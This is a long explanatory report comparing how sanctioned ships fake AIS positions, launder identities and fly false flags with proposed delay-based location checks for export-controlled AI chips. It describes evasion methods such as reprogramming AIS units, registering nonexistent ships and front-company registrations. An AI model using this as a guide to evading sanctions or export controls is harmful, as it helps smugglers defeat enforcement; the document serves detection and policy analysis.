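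These invented voyages could still conflict with real traffic. On the morning of 28 October 2024, AIS showed four gas carriers at two of the port's berths, while a satellite image showed only two ships. A few days later, the small carrier *Alba Gas* appeared to arrive at a berth where another ship was already reporting its position. The *Alba Gas* signal soon moved about 100 metres east, and later another 200 metres, which suggests a person or a program had noticed the overlap and corrected it. Satellite images still showed no ship at the new position.

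The paperwork matched the false tracks. A cargo manifest for another carrier, *Horizon 1*, listed it as having loaded at Khor al Zubair on 24 September 2024, which agreed with its AIS track. This match would have reassured a buyer, but it was weak evidence if the same people had produced both records.

Records kept by someone other than the shipowner are more useful. Marine Link's *Iraq Identifies Tankers Spoofing to Conceal Their Location* (July 2025) reported that Iraq's state oil marketing company had identified several suspect tankers that were missing from its official loading schedules. This check works without satellites but relies on honest officials, and the United States has sanctioned an Iraqi deputy oil minister over a scheme to export Iranian crude as Iraqi.

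Lloyd's List's *Origin unknown* estimates that 92 tankers and gas carriers faked nearly 400 voyages to the port in the first five months of 2025, almost half of all the calls there in the AIS data. At least 14 of the 29 tankers the United States sanctioned that December had broadcast false tracks in the first half of the year, according to Lloyd's List's *Fake Iraq callers sanctioned in latest US targeting of Iran's 'shadow fleet'*.

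Veith Huesmann, chief analyst at the International Union of Marine Insurance, counts more than 900 falsified voyages to the port between January 2025 and July 2026 (*Stats Snacks*, 2026). Before the war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, there were 45 to 78 a month. In March, after Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed, there were six. From April there were 20 to 26 a month, and the share of reported calls that were false rose from about 45% to 57%.

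A simple explanation for the fall in March is that smugglers, like everyone else, could not get their tankers through the strait. Huesmann argues instead that deceivers need a fleet of real ships to hide among. But false calls have outnumbered real ones in every month since the war began, so a shortage of real ships did not stop deceivers for long.

Elsewhere, tankers faking their positions have adapted less. Lloyd's List Intelligence found more than 50 tankers a month falsifying their positions off Malaysia, a busy area for ship-to-ship transfers. The circles and straight lines described above come from there. Ships around Venezuela responded to American enforcement by claiming positions further away, and HFW reports that they now broadcast locations in Africa, Europe or Asia.

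### When jamming moves honest ships

A ship with an honest crew may also report a false position. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals that a navigation receiver needs. GPS spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver calculates the wrong position and the AIS unit broadcasts it. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) explains that jamming often leaves a ship with no valid position, while spoofing distorts its track. News reports and tracking companies often call both "jamming".

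The war with Iran brought widespread interference. Lloyd's List reported 3,719 incidents affecting 2,694 ships in the Middle East Gulf and the Gulf of Oman between 28 February and 7 March 2026. Estimates for 7 March alone vary widely. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 559 affected ships, while Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* gives more than 1,650. The companies probably count affected ships differently, so their figures are more useful for following trends than for establishing a total.

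Interference can make honest ships fail the tests used to catch ships that report false positions. Windward found ships reporting positions at airports and a nuclear power plant, and warned of false compliance alerts. Insurance Journal's *Ship Clusters and Speeding Tankers Point to Hormuz Jamming* (2026) describes clusters of more than 200 ships, some apparently travelling at over 100 knots. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) reports that ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to sail in long straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts who relied only on speed and regularity would have flagged all of these ships.

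Interference continued through the year. In August, the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (UKMTO, 2026), from the British office that relays security warnings to merchant ships, said reports of interference were below their March peak. But in November, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that jamming near the strait was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day. Shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

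### Telling a jammed ship from a lying one

To distinguish deliberate falsification from interference, analysts first check the positions of nearby ships. Interference affects every receiver in an area, so ships with different owners and cargoes all report wrong positions at the same time. When a tanker broadcasts a deliberately false position, the ships around it usually continue to report normal ones.

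*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into software that searches AIS data from around the world. The software first picks out jumps that a ship could not physically make, then keeps only those in which several ships jump from one area to another at about the same time. The results show repeated interference in the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and elsewhere. Some errors, including data gaps and tracks that jump back to port, still get through in busy waters, and the researchers caution that AIS data alone cannot establish who or what caused an event.

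Duration also helps distinguish interference from a false track that hides a loading. Lloyd's List found that interference events in the first days of the war with Iran typically lasted three to four hours. A false track that hides a loading has to last as long as the trip, which usually takes days or weeks.

The record of the *Skipper*, a tanker that US forces seized in December 2025, shows both kinds of false position within hours of each other. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) found that on 5 July the tanker's reported position jumped to an Iranian oil terminal and circled there for 33 minutes. SkyTruth attributes this to outside interference, which has become common in the region.

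A few hours later, a different false track began and lasted until 9 July. It showed the *Skipper* heading towards Iraqi waters, with movements that were unrealistic for a ship. Early on 6 July, radar found nothing at the reported position, although the tanker is 333 metres long. TankerTrackers.com placed the tanker at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal on 8 July. From late October, the *Skipper* seemed to drift off Guyana for six weeks, but a satellite image from 18 November showed it at an oil terminal in Venezuela. Jamming could explain the 33 minutes of circling, but it could not plausibly explain two long false tracks that each covered a visit to an oil terminal.

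Ships that send false positions at the same time are sometimes doing so deliberately, however. In October 2026, Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London reported that at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea had used identical devices to send false positions. According to h.ua's *12 Shadow Fleet Tankers in the Black Sea Faked AIS Coordinates in Sync* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the tankers' coordinates were frozen, with no natural drift, and all the frozen messages arrived at 08:13 UTC. Six of the tankers also appeared in two places at once, including the *Pirop*, which was reporting positions some 800 kilometres apart.

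A rule that treats simultaneous errors as interference could have wrongly cleared these ships. Interference would not normally make one ship broadcast two positions at once, and it would have affected other ships nearby as well as sanctioned tankers. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) reports that the operators were trying to avoid Ukrainian drone attacks as well as sanctions.

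Chips will also sometimes fail location checks when their owners have done nothing wrong. For instance, a network fault near a data centre could delay the replies of every chip inside. A checker could start by finding out, as ship analysts do, whether neighbouring chips failed at the same time. But the ships in a strait have hundreds of different owners, who are unlikely to be lying together, while a single company may control every chip in a data centre. Simultaneous failures are therefore much weaker evidence of an innocent cause for chips than for ships, unless data centres with different owners in the same area show the same fault.

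## Ships under stolen or invented identities, and what enforcement followed

Investigators can expose a false position by showing that the ship is not there. This does not work when a ship reports its true position under a false identity, because a satellite image will show a ship of about the right size at that position. Some owners of sanctioned ships have therefore given them new identities, and a few have obtained official IMO numbers for ships that never existed.

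The simplest method is to reprogram the AIS unit with another MMSI and paint a new name on the hull. As Boling, Kuo and colleagues explain in *Unmasked* (2021), a study for the research group C4ADS, seafarers share the passcodes for some units in online forums, and an owner can also buy a second unit. But a borrowed identity is risky because the ship it belongs to may broadcast at the same time, and the registry describes that ship instead of the one using its identity.

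The study mainly examines a more elaborate fraud, which the researchers call vessel identity laundering. Operators obtain a new IMO number for an imaginary ship, then use it to give a sanctioned ship a clean record. The researchers found at least 11 ships involved in such schemes, mostly linked to North Korea.

### How operators registered ships that did not exist

The tanker *Kingsway* took on an invented identity. The UN Security Council sanctioned it in December 2017 for transferring fuel to a North Korean tanker, and the next month Taiwan turned it away from the port of Kaohsiung. It sailed to Singapore, where its grey deck was soon partly green. Its operators then probably used false documents to obtain an IMO number for a supposed Mongolian-flagged tanker. The researchers don't know what the operators claimed, but the operators may have presented the ship as a Chinese coastal vessel,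 which would not have needed a number until it began sailing abroad.

The *Kingsway* began broadcasting a false identity in July 2018. In January 2021 it anchored off Kaohsiung again, this time as the *Shun Fa*, and stayed for a month. South Korea detained it that May.

The tanker *Subblic* got its new identity through another ship. In February 2018 a Japanese surveillance aircraft photographed the *Subblic* transferring oil to a North Korean tanker, and the *Subblic* stopped broadcasting under its own identity. Meanwhile, a shipyard in Bangkok was rebuilding the deck of the *Smooth Sea 28*, a tanker built in 1986 with no record of wrongdoing. The *Smooth Sea 28* reached a shipyard in Fujian, China, on 22 September 2018. Four days later, according to maritime records, the yard launched a new tanker of similar dimensions, the *Smooth Sea 22*. The researchers concluded that the *Smooth Sea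 22* was the *Smooth Sea 28* with a new deck and a new IMO number.

This left the *Smooth Sea 28*'s original identity free for another ship to use. In March 2019 a company whose only other ship was the *Subblic* became the registered owner of that identity, now renamed *Hai Zhou 168*, in effect acquiring a ship's papers without the ship. The *Subblic* then broadcast as the *Hai Zhou 168* in Taiwanese waters and on voyages to North Korea. Another tanker accused of supplying North Korea used the same identity in May 2020, so the two ships' operators were probably coordinating their use of it.

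### What gave the ships away

The false identities had official numbers and matching AIS broadcasts, so investigators had to compare several kinds of evidence. Satellite images showed the *Kingsway*'s deck half repainted. They also showed that the *Subblic* was using the *Hai Zhou 168* identity, even though its deck was now orange. According to The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, UN investigators similarly found a ship broadcasting as the *Mouson 328* that had the shape and dimensions of the *New Konk*, another tanker in the North Korean trade.

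A ship's length is harder to disguise than its paint. The same network managed the *Kingsway* and the *Twins Bull* and laundered their identities at the same time. At first, the *Kingsway* used a registration for a ship about 5 metres shorter than itself, and the *Twins Bull* used one for a ship about 6 metres longer. The two ships swapped false identities in the Taiwanese port of Keelung in late 2018, apparently to correct the mistake. During the swap, both broadcast the same IMO number for two days, although each ship should have its own.

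Past tracks can show one identity ending where another begins. On 2 January 2019, the *Smooth Sea 28*'s signal disappeared near the Fujian shipyard. Three minutes later, about 300 metres away, the *Smooth Sea 22* broadcast for the first time. The cargo ship *Xin Sheng Hai*, accused of carrying North Korean coal, stopped broadcasting six hours before its false identity, the *Talent Ace*, appeared. South Korea detained the ship a month later and found papers on board that presented it as applying for an IMO number for the first time.

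The same clue helped in a more recent case, which involved a real ship. SynMax's analysts reported in gCaptain that the gas carrier *CCH Gas* stopped broadcasting near Hong Kong on 24 December 2025. Two days later a "new" carrier, the *LNG Soars*, appeared with a different flag and MMSI. In satellite images, the two matched in length and deck layout.

Registry records also contained clues, such as owners with no history of running ships. In May 2020, IMO databases began listing as "never existed" one of the two numbers that the *Kingsway* and *Twins Bull* had used. The other number had been registered under the same flag and to a similar kind of owner, but the *Kingsway* used it for another year.

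Most of these clues are weak on their own. Shipyards repaint ships for legitimate reasons, and records go out of date. Woon and Ong compared public ship databases and found that one still listed a tanker under an old name after two name changes. It also helped Boling and colleagues that they started with ships already suspected of supplying North Korea. Their 11 cases show that the method works, but not how many other ships have used it.

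### Why a registry is only as sound as its enrolment step

When the *Kingsway* returned to Kaohsiung as the *Shun Fa*, it would have passed checks of its position against its AIS broadcast and of its IMO number against the registry. The fraud was in the registry entry itself, which every later check relied on. The only mismatch was the name, because the IMO's records still listed the ship as the *Apex*, a false name it had used until November 2019. This alone would not have exposed the ship, since honest ships also change names and records often lag behind.

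At the time, the company IHS Markit assigned IMO numbers on the IMO's behalf. According to Boling and colleagues, the process had failed to establish that the ship was real, that it had never had a number before, and that its documents were genuine. They argue that an inspector who went aboard the *Smooth Sea 22* would immediately have seen that it was old. They recommend that the IMO require engine and hull numbers, confirm certificates with the bodies that supposedly issued them, and regularly ask for new photographs. Splash247's *New report highlights the rise of vessel identity laundering* reported that the IMO was investigating the findings.

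A chip registry could avoid part of this problem because a manufacturer can record each chip's key at the factory, which would make inventing a chip's identity much harder than inventing a ship's. But the registry would also need each chip's owner and approved location, which would come from sales documents. If a front company registered its own data centre as the approved location, its chips could pass every location check without spoofing while serving a forbidden customer.

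Inspections at enrolment would help, provided the inspector can identify the hardware, since chip smugglers have already shown inspectors fake servers. The *Hai Zhou 168* case shows that an identity can be valuable without the object it belongs to. If someone could extract a chip's key, they could sell it in the same way.

### Dead ships' numbers and false flags

An operator can also take the number of a ship that no longer exists. The laden tanker that Insurance Journal described arriving off Malaysia from Venezuela was one of these "zombie ships", using the identity of a tanker scrapped years earlier. The real ship no longer broadcasts, so nobody will see two ships with one number. But anyone who looks up the number in an accurate registry will find that the ship is gone. Boling and colleagues suggest publishing a list of cancelled numbers to make this check easier.

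False flags are more common. A ship flies a false flag when it claims to be on a country's register but is not. Countries can report such ships to the IMO, which then marks them as falsely flagged in its public database. IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* explains that the mark changes once the ship registers under a new flag.

The IMO counted 529 falsely flagged ships in the year to April 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026). Nearly 40 countries had found ships using their flags without permission. Of the 529 ships, 356 had no classification society, an organisation that certifies a ship's construction and condition, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*. Because the count depends on countries noticing and reporting misuse, the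 true number is probably higher, and some of the recent increase may reflect better reporting.

*Flags of inconvenience*, from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, counts only ships carrying Russian oil. It found that 113 of them flew a false flag at some point in the first nine months of 2025. In September, 90 were flying one, six times as many as in December 2024. The 113 ships carried 13% of the Russian oil moved by the "shadow" fleet over the nine months, worth €4.7 billion.

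Asking the country concerned can be enough to expose a false flag. SynMax's analysts report that 24 sanctioned ships had false registrations in Malawi, which has no legitimate ship registry. The ships kept sailing even though these registrations were easy to disprove, which suggests that something other than detection was limiting enforcement.

### How long governments took to sanction ships that spoofed

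In May 2020 the US State Department, Treasury and Coast Guard described most of these tricks in an advisory on deceptive shipping practices. It covered AIS manipulation, altered ship names and IMO numbers, forged documents and false flags, and urged shipowners, insurers, banks and others to look for these warning signs. In April 2025 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issued another advisory, on Iranian oil. SynMax's analysts say it extended the expected checks across the whole chain of maritime services.

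Governments also sanctioned many ships in 2025. OFAC listed about 183 on 10 January alone, and by the end of the year the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had made more than 1,400 listings between them. Listing a ship is much easier than seizing it. OFAC needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a ship meets the criteria, while criminal prosecutors have to prove that someone broke the law deliberately.

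*AIS spoofing* (2025), by Kpler, which sells ship-tracking data, tries to measure the delay between spoofing and sanctions. Using data from January 2024 to July 2025, Kpler examined nearly 1,000 sanctioned ships and identified 261 that had spoofed AIS before governments sanctioned them. Of these 261 ships, 61 were sanctioned three to six months after they first spoofed, 59 were sanctioned after six to nine months, and 80.1% were sanctioned within a year.

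Kpler presents this as evidence that spoofing leads quickly to sanctions, and says that 80.1% of ships "caught spoofing" were sanctioned within a year. But every ship in the sample was eventually sanctioned, so the figure leaves out every spoofer that escaped. About 209 of the 261 ships were listed within a year. If *U* is the number of spoofing ships that were never listed, the real share is

209 / (261 + *U*)

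This equals 80% only if *U* is zero. If another 261 ships spoofed and escaped, it falls to 40%, and if 1,000 did, it falls to 17%. Kpler's data can't show which is closest to the truth.

The delay may not measure a response to spoofing either. Any ship that first spoofed between April and October 2024 and was listed by OFAC on 10 January 2025 would show a delay of three to nine months, whatever the reason for its listing. One large round of sanctions could therefore explain much of the pattern.

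A better study would follow every ship in a group that spoofed, such as the 92 tankers and gas carriers that Lloyd's List identified as faking voyages to Khor al Zubair in early 2025. Researchers could count how many were later sanctioned, how many were seized, and how many faced no consequences.

### The seizure of the *Skipper*

The tanker *Skipper*, whose false tracks off Iraq and Guyana hid visits to oil terminals, combined several kinds of deception. OFAC had sanctioned it on 3 November 2022 under its earlier name, *Adisa*. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Immediate Sale of Shadow Tanker After Landing Crude Oil Cargo* reports that the ship had no known registry after 2022 and that its last known inspection was in 2019. It continued to trade, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker and 1.8M Barrels of Crude* alleges that it delivered about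 three million barrels of Iranian crude to Syria in 2024.

A US judge signed a warrant to seize a tanker on 26 November 2025. *US Seized Tanker Just As Warrant Was Set To Expire* (Ward, 2025) reports that American forces boarded the ship on 10 December, the warrant's last day. It was the first seizure of a Venezuelan oil cargo since the United States imposed sanctions on that trade in 2019. Windward's *The Dark Fleet Is No Longer Invisible* reports that the ship's AIS position at the time was more than 500 nautical miles from its true position.

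The false position helped show that the operators were hiding something, but the legal case for taking the ship depended on other facts. Normally, only the country whose flag a ship flies may authorise a boarding on the high seas. The *Skipper* sailed under a Guyanese flag that Guyana had not granted, so the United States treated it as stateless and therefore not protected by this rule. To keep the ship and its oil, the US government used a law that lets it confiscate property that gives someone influence over a terrorist organisation, in this case Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

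Barr and Colarossi (2026), in *High Seas Vessel Forfeitures Face Constitutional Headwinds*, doubted that this would be enough. They noted that being stateless might justify boarding a ship but does not necessarily justify confiscating it. The government had not alleged any link between the ship and the United States, and the courts had not settled whether the confiscation law applied without one.

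On 4 December 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case without ruling on whether the *Skipper* had lied about its position or flag. The government had relied on a rule that lets it bring cases there when the property is in a foreign country, and the judge held that the high seas are not a foreign country. The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026) reports that the government can appeal and had already sold the oil. A year after the boarding, the evidence of deception was strong, but the government had no court judgment giving it the ship.

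### Boardings in 2026 and how tanker owners responded

Windward counted nine interceptions of sanctioned, stateless tankers in just over eight weeks, up to early February (Schuler, 2026, *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry*). In May, US forces seized the *Skywave* in the Indian Ocean. British forces boarded the *Smyrtos*, and in June a court ordered its captain held for trial on sanctions charges (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *UK Court Holds Captain of Shadow Fleet Tanker for Trial*).

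Some crews tried to change flags while being chased. The crew of the *Bella 1* renamed it *Marinera* and claimed Russian registration while the US Coast Guard pursued it across the Atlantic. American forces seized it in January. It reached a scrapyard in Bangladesh in November while its Russian owner was still contesting the sale, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026).

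Other owners moved their ships to the Russian register before anyone boarded them. Windward expected at least 120 falsely flagged tankers to do so. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports a sharp rise in Russian registrations in late 2025 and early 2026, and attributes it to more frequent detentions and to other registries turning these ships away. Russia can no longer easily deny its connection to the ships. But *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, points out that a genuine Russian registration also takes away European coastal states' best legal argument for stopping them, which is that they are stateless.

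### Did sanctions stop ships from trading?

The evidence that listing ships under sanctions works comes mainly from the governments that list them. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, said that listed ships lose about 73% of their ability to carry Russian oil. But sanctioned ships still carried 44% of Russia's seaborne crude exports in the first nine months of 2025, according to CREA figures cited by SynMax's analysts.

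Both figures could be right. Governments had listed so many tankers that the ships could still carry a lot of oil between them, even if they were much less active. Some ships may also have switched to Iranian or Venezuelan cargoes, which a measure of Russian oil would not include. To find out how much listing itself reduced trade, researchers would need to compare listed ships with unlisted ones of similar age and size, and count every cargo they carried.

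One reading of this history is that better detection has made evasion more expensive. Operators have paid for false documents, repainting and, in one case, a rebuild that took nearly two years, and the boardings of 2026 pushed many of them onto the Russian register. Another reading is that governments watched obvious deception for years and did little about it because they lacked either the legal power or the will to act.

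The case of the *Skipper* supports the second reading for the years before December 2025. OFAC had identified the ship three years earlier, and its lack of a valid registration was easy to check. American policy then changed. Barr and Colarossi link the new willingness to seize ships on the high seas to the campaign to remove Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Owners changed their behaviour within weeks of the first boardings, which suggests that detection deters evasion mainly when owners expect someone to act on it.

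Chip enforcers would face a different legal problem, because a data centre is always inside some country's territory. If a location check exposed a diverted chip in a country unwilling to help, BIS could not send officers into the building. It could still deny the operator and its suppliers further American chips. That threat would matter more to a company that needs regular upgrades than to the owner of a 20-year-old tanker.

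## Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

Delay-based location verification sets an upper bound on a chip's distance from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a few milliseconds must have come from within a few hundred kilometres.

The idea is much older than the controls on AI chips. Schäfer credits Brands and Chaum with first addressing how to check location claims, in 1993, and Sastry and colleagues with defining "in-region verification" (checking whether a device is inside a stated area) in 2003. Brass and Aarne applied the idea to AI chips in a 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia now requires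 cloud operators outside the United States to run its own verification software.

### Why GPS and internet addresses are weaker evidence

GPS also measures delay. A receiver times signals from several satellites to calculate its own position, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) explains that internet delays are a much rougher guide to distance than satellite delays. A landmark server therefore cannot come close to GPS's precision.

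GPS is hard to rely on because the chip's owner would control the receiver and could falsify the reported position, as a ship's crew can. IAPS cites one team that built a working GPS spoofer for about $200 and another that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. GPS signals also often fail to get through data centre walls.

Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast signals that a receiver can authenticate. A later IAPS note on implementation suggests using them to supplement delay measurements at data centres near borders. The data centres' owners would have to install antennas, and someone might still record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another.

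Looking up a chip's internet address is cheaper but easier to defeat. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot point out in *CPV* that public tables link blocks of addresses to places, and that a user can borrow an address in another country through a proxy or virtual private network. This does not defeat a timed check, because the detour makes the reply slower.

Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET judged the available methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria; the others were not secure enough.

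### One exchange, step by step

Erich Grunewald of IAPS described the method to Transformer using a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A landmark server at a known location would check it as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives.
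4. The landmark checks the signature against the certificate that the manufacturer issued for that chip.
5. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.

The shortest time is the most informative because congestion and detours can only slow a reply down. The random number matters for timing as well as identity, because an owner who could predict the challenge could send the answer early and make the chip seem closer than it is. Ordinary internet pings, the test messages that network engineers use to measure delay, lack this protection. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* reports that researchers who manipulated both the delays and the unprotected timing messages could forge a position to within a few tens of kilometres of the intended one.

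Nvidia's recent graphics processing units (GPUs), the most widely used AI chips, can already produce the signature. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how each GPU derives a signing key from a secret fused into its hardware and measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates links that key to Nvidia. Nvidia built the feature so customers could confirm they were using a genuine, uncompromised GPU. IAPS therefore expects that a firmware update could add location checks to existing chips.

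The chip could measure the delay instead of the landmark doing so. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this as a way to protect privacy, since the chip could then report only that it was in an allowed area. But the checker would have to trust the chip's hardware to measure time correctly, whereas a landmark can rely on its own clock.

### Turning a delay into a distance

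Suppose the landmark measures a round-trip time *T*, and the chip needs at least *P* to process the challenge and sign it. The signal has then been travelling for at most *T* − *P*. It covers the distance *d* twice, at a speed of at most *v*, so

2*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *P*)

and therefore

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *P*) / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. No signal, including one sent by radio or laser, can travel faster than light does in a vacuum, which is about 300 km per millisecond.

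Every millisecond that the landmark subtracts for processing (*P*) shortens the fibre limit by 100 km. If a chip can sign in less time than *P*, the calculated limit will be too short and the chip could be beyond it. Subtracting nothing is safer, but it enlarges the area where the chip could be.

A landmark in Johor, at the southern end of peninsular Malaysia, might measure a round trip of 4 ms after subtracting processing time. The chip would then have to be within 400 km of the landmark if the signal travelled through fibre, and within 600 km whatever it travelled through. This rules out Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because a chip there would need at least 26 ms to answer through fibre and more than 17 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

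A checker would have to base the cut-off on the distance to the nearest forbidden place, though. The Chinese island of Hainan is a little under 2,000 km from Johor, so a reply within 13 ms would rule out all of mainland China and Hainan under the absolute limit. The same reply would not show whether the chip was in Malaysia, since Singapore and parts of Indonesia are much closer to Johor than Hainan is.

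A slow reply proves very little. If the landmark measures a delay of 30 ms, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be nearby on a badly routed connection. The method can confirm that a chip is near the landmark, but it cannot prove that the chip is far away.

### The Japan and China example

Brass and Aarne tested the calculation in the IAPS study with real delays between data centres. They imagined two Japanese companies that each buy a chip. One installs its chip in Tokyo as declared, and the other resells its chip to a restricted company in Shanghai. The nearest landmark to both chips is in Osaka.

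The one-way delay from Tokyo to Osaka was 4.665 ms. Multiplying by 200 km per millisecond puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. The delay from Shanghai was 24.24 ms, which puts the chip within 4,848 km, an area that covers much of East Asia. BIS could therefore clear the Tokyo chip and investigate the Shanghai one. Part of North Korea is also within 933 km of Osaka, but Brass and Aarne thought its internet connections were too poor for a chip there to respond in under 5 ms.

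Both distance limits are much longer than the true distances from Osaka, which are about 400 km for Tokyo and 1,360 km for Shanghai. The example also assumes that signals travel through ordinary fibre. At the absolute speed limit, the circle for the Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 km and just includes Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this problem, and Brass and Aarne left one out only for the exercise.

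Other routes are much worse. A packet they traced from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. At 356 ms the fibre limit is 35,600 km, so the delay can't rule out any location, since no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Brass and Aarne estimated from their own tests that a checker using the absolute limit might fail to clear truthfully declared chips more than half the time.

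### Calibrating the landmarks

Later proposals try to reduce these failures by measuring how fast each part of the internet is. In *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, landmarks ping one another. Since their positions are known, each measurement pairs a delay with a true distance. The later IAPS note recommends this approach, with a curve drawn so that about 95% of the observed distances fall below it. The curve gives an estimated maximum distance for any new delay. For instance, if nearly all 10 ms replies in a region come from within 400 km, the landmark can use 400 km as its limit instead of the 1,000 km that fibre would allow.

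Calibration makes the area smaller, but the result is no longer a physical limit. Even without cheating, about one measurement in twenty would put the chip closer to the landmark than it is. If the errors at five landmarks were independent, all five limits would be correct only 77% of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>). A calibrated limit can also fail when a chip has an unusually direct connection.

Each measurement defines a circle around a landmark, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. If two landmarks are 700 km apart and each measurement puts the chip within 400 km, the overlap is a lens-shaped area about 100 km wide and 390 km long. A third landmark to one side would shrink this area. But the overlap stays large if all the landmarks are on the same side of the chip.

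With 450 landmarks, Sheng and colleagues could confine about 45% of honest computers to within 100 km of their claimed position, and about 95% to within 1,000 km. The IAPS note calls this similar to a European experiment by Kohls and Diaz, which achieved a median error below 100 km with 80 landmarks. But Kohls and Diaz's error is the distance between the estimated and true positions, while Sheng and colleagues report how far a computer could be from its claimed position without contradicting the measurements. An enforcer needs the measure Sheng and colleagues used, and by that measure more than half of honest computers could have been over 100 km away.

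This precision is still enough for many export control decisions. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that the method would show which country a chip is in, and so identify chips that very likely have not been smuggled. BIS would then have a shorter list of chips to investigate.

It also helps to check a claimed location instead of searching for an unknown one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses delay only to reject claimed locations that the measurements contradict, which it describes as the easier task. If a chip registry lists a data centre in Tokyo, the checker can choose nearby landmarks in advance and learn how long a reply from that building normally takes. A sudden change in that time might mean that somebody has moved the chip, or that the data centre has changed its internet provider.

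### Where to put landmarks, and what they cost

Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen landmarks would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe would need only a few each, because they are far from China and Russia. East Asia and eastern Europe would need about one for each major city or small region. Good accuracy worldwide is a more demanding goal, which would take fewer than 500 landmarks according to earlier research cited by AI Frontiers.

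The IAPS note recommends renting servers in data centres that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, because some cloud companies carry traffic over private networks that add delay. In countries with less developed networks, even domestic traffic may go abroad and come back. Chip owners would also have to open their firewalls to the landmarks.

Cost estimates have risen since 2024, when Brass and Aarne expected that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. They estimated that each server would cost $2,000 to $6,500 a year after installation, so fifty servers would cost at most $325,000 a year. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware. They still call this low compared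 with chipmakers' profits.

Someone also has to run the network. Avellar and Grunewald assign the job to chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD. CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest when it checks where they went.

### Why border regions stay hard

A landmark can rule out a place only if the chip replies faster than a signal could travel from the landmark to that place and back. The closer the landmark is to forbidden territory, the faster the reply must be. The table gives the shortest possible round trip for four places that a checker might want to rule out.

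| Landmark | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Fastest reply through fibre | Fastest reply by any means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17.3 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | 13.6 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A chip that really is in Johor can lose many milliseconds to slow routers and indirect cables and still pass the test. A chip in the Polish city of Gdańsk would have to respond within a millisecond to show that it was not across the border in Russia's Kaliningrad region, so a single busy router could make it fail.

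More landmarks help because a server in the same city as the chip can receive very fast replies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a landmark very close to the chip could locate it very precisely. But Brass and Aarne warn that covering a border region well would take several sites in each city of interest, which would raise the cost and leave more servers within reach of a hostile government.

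A checker could test whether the measurements allow the chip to be in Gdańsk or whether they rule out Kaliningrad. A chip in Kaliningrad with a slightly slow connection would pass the first test but fail the second, because the area of possible positions would cover both cities. Export enforcement needs the second, stricter test, even though more chips whose reported location is true will fail it.

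### What a chip's owner can and cannot fake

A chip's owner has much less freedom to fake a location than a ship's crew, who can claim any position in the world. The owner can make the chip seem further away than it is by holding a reply back or sending it on a detour, but making it seem nearer is hard because the delay cannot easily be reduced.

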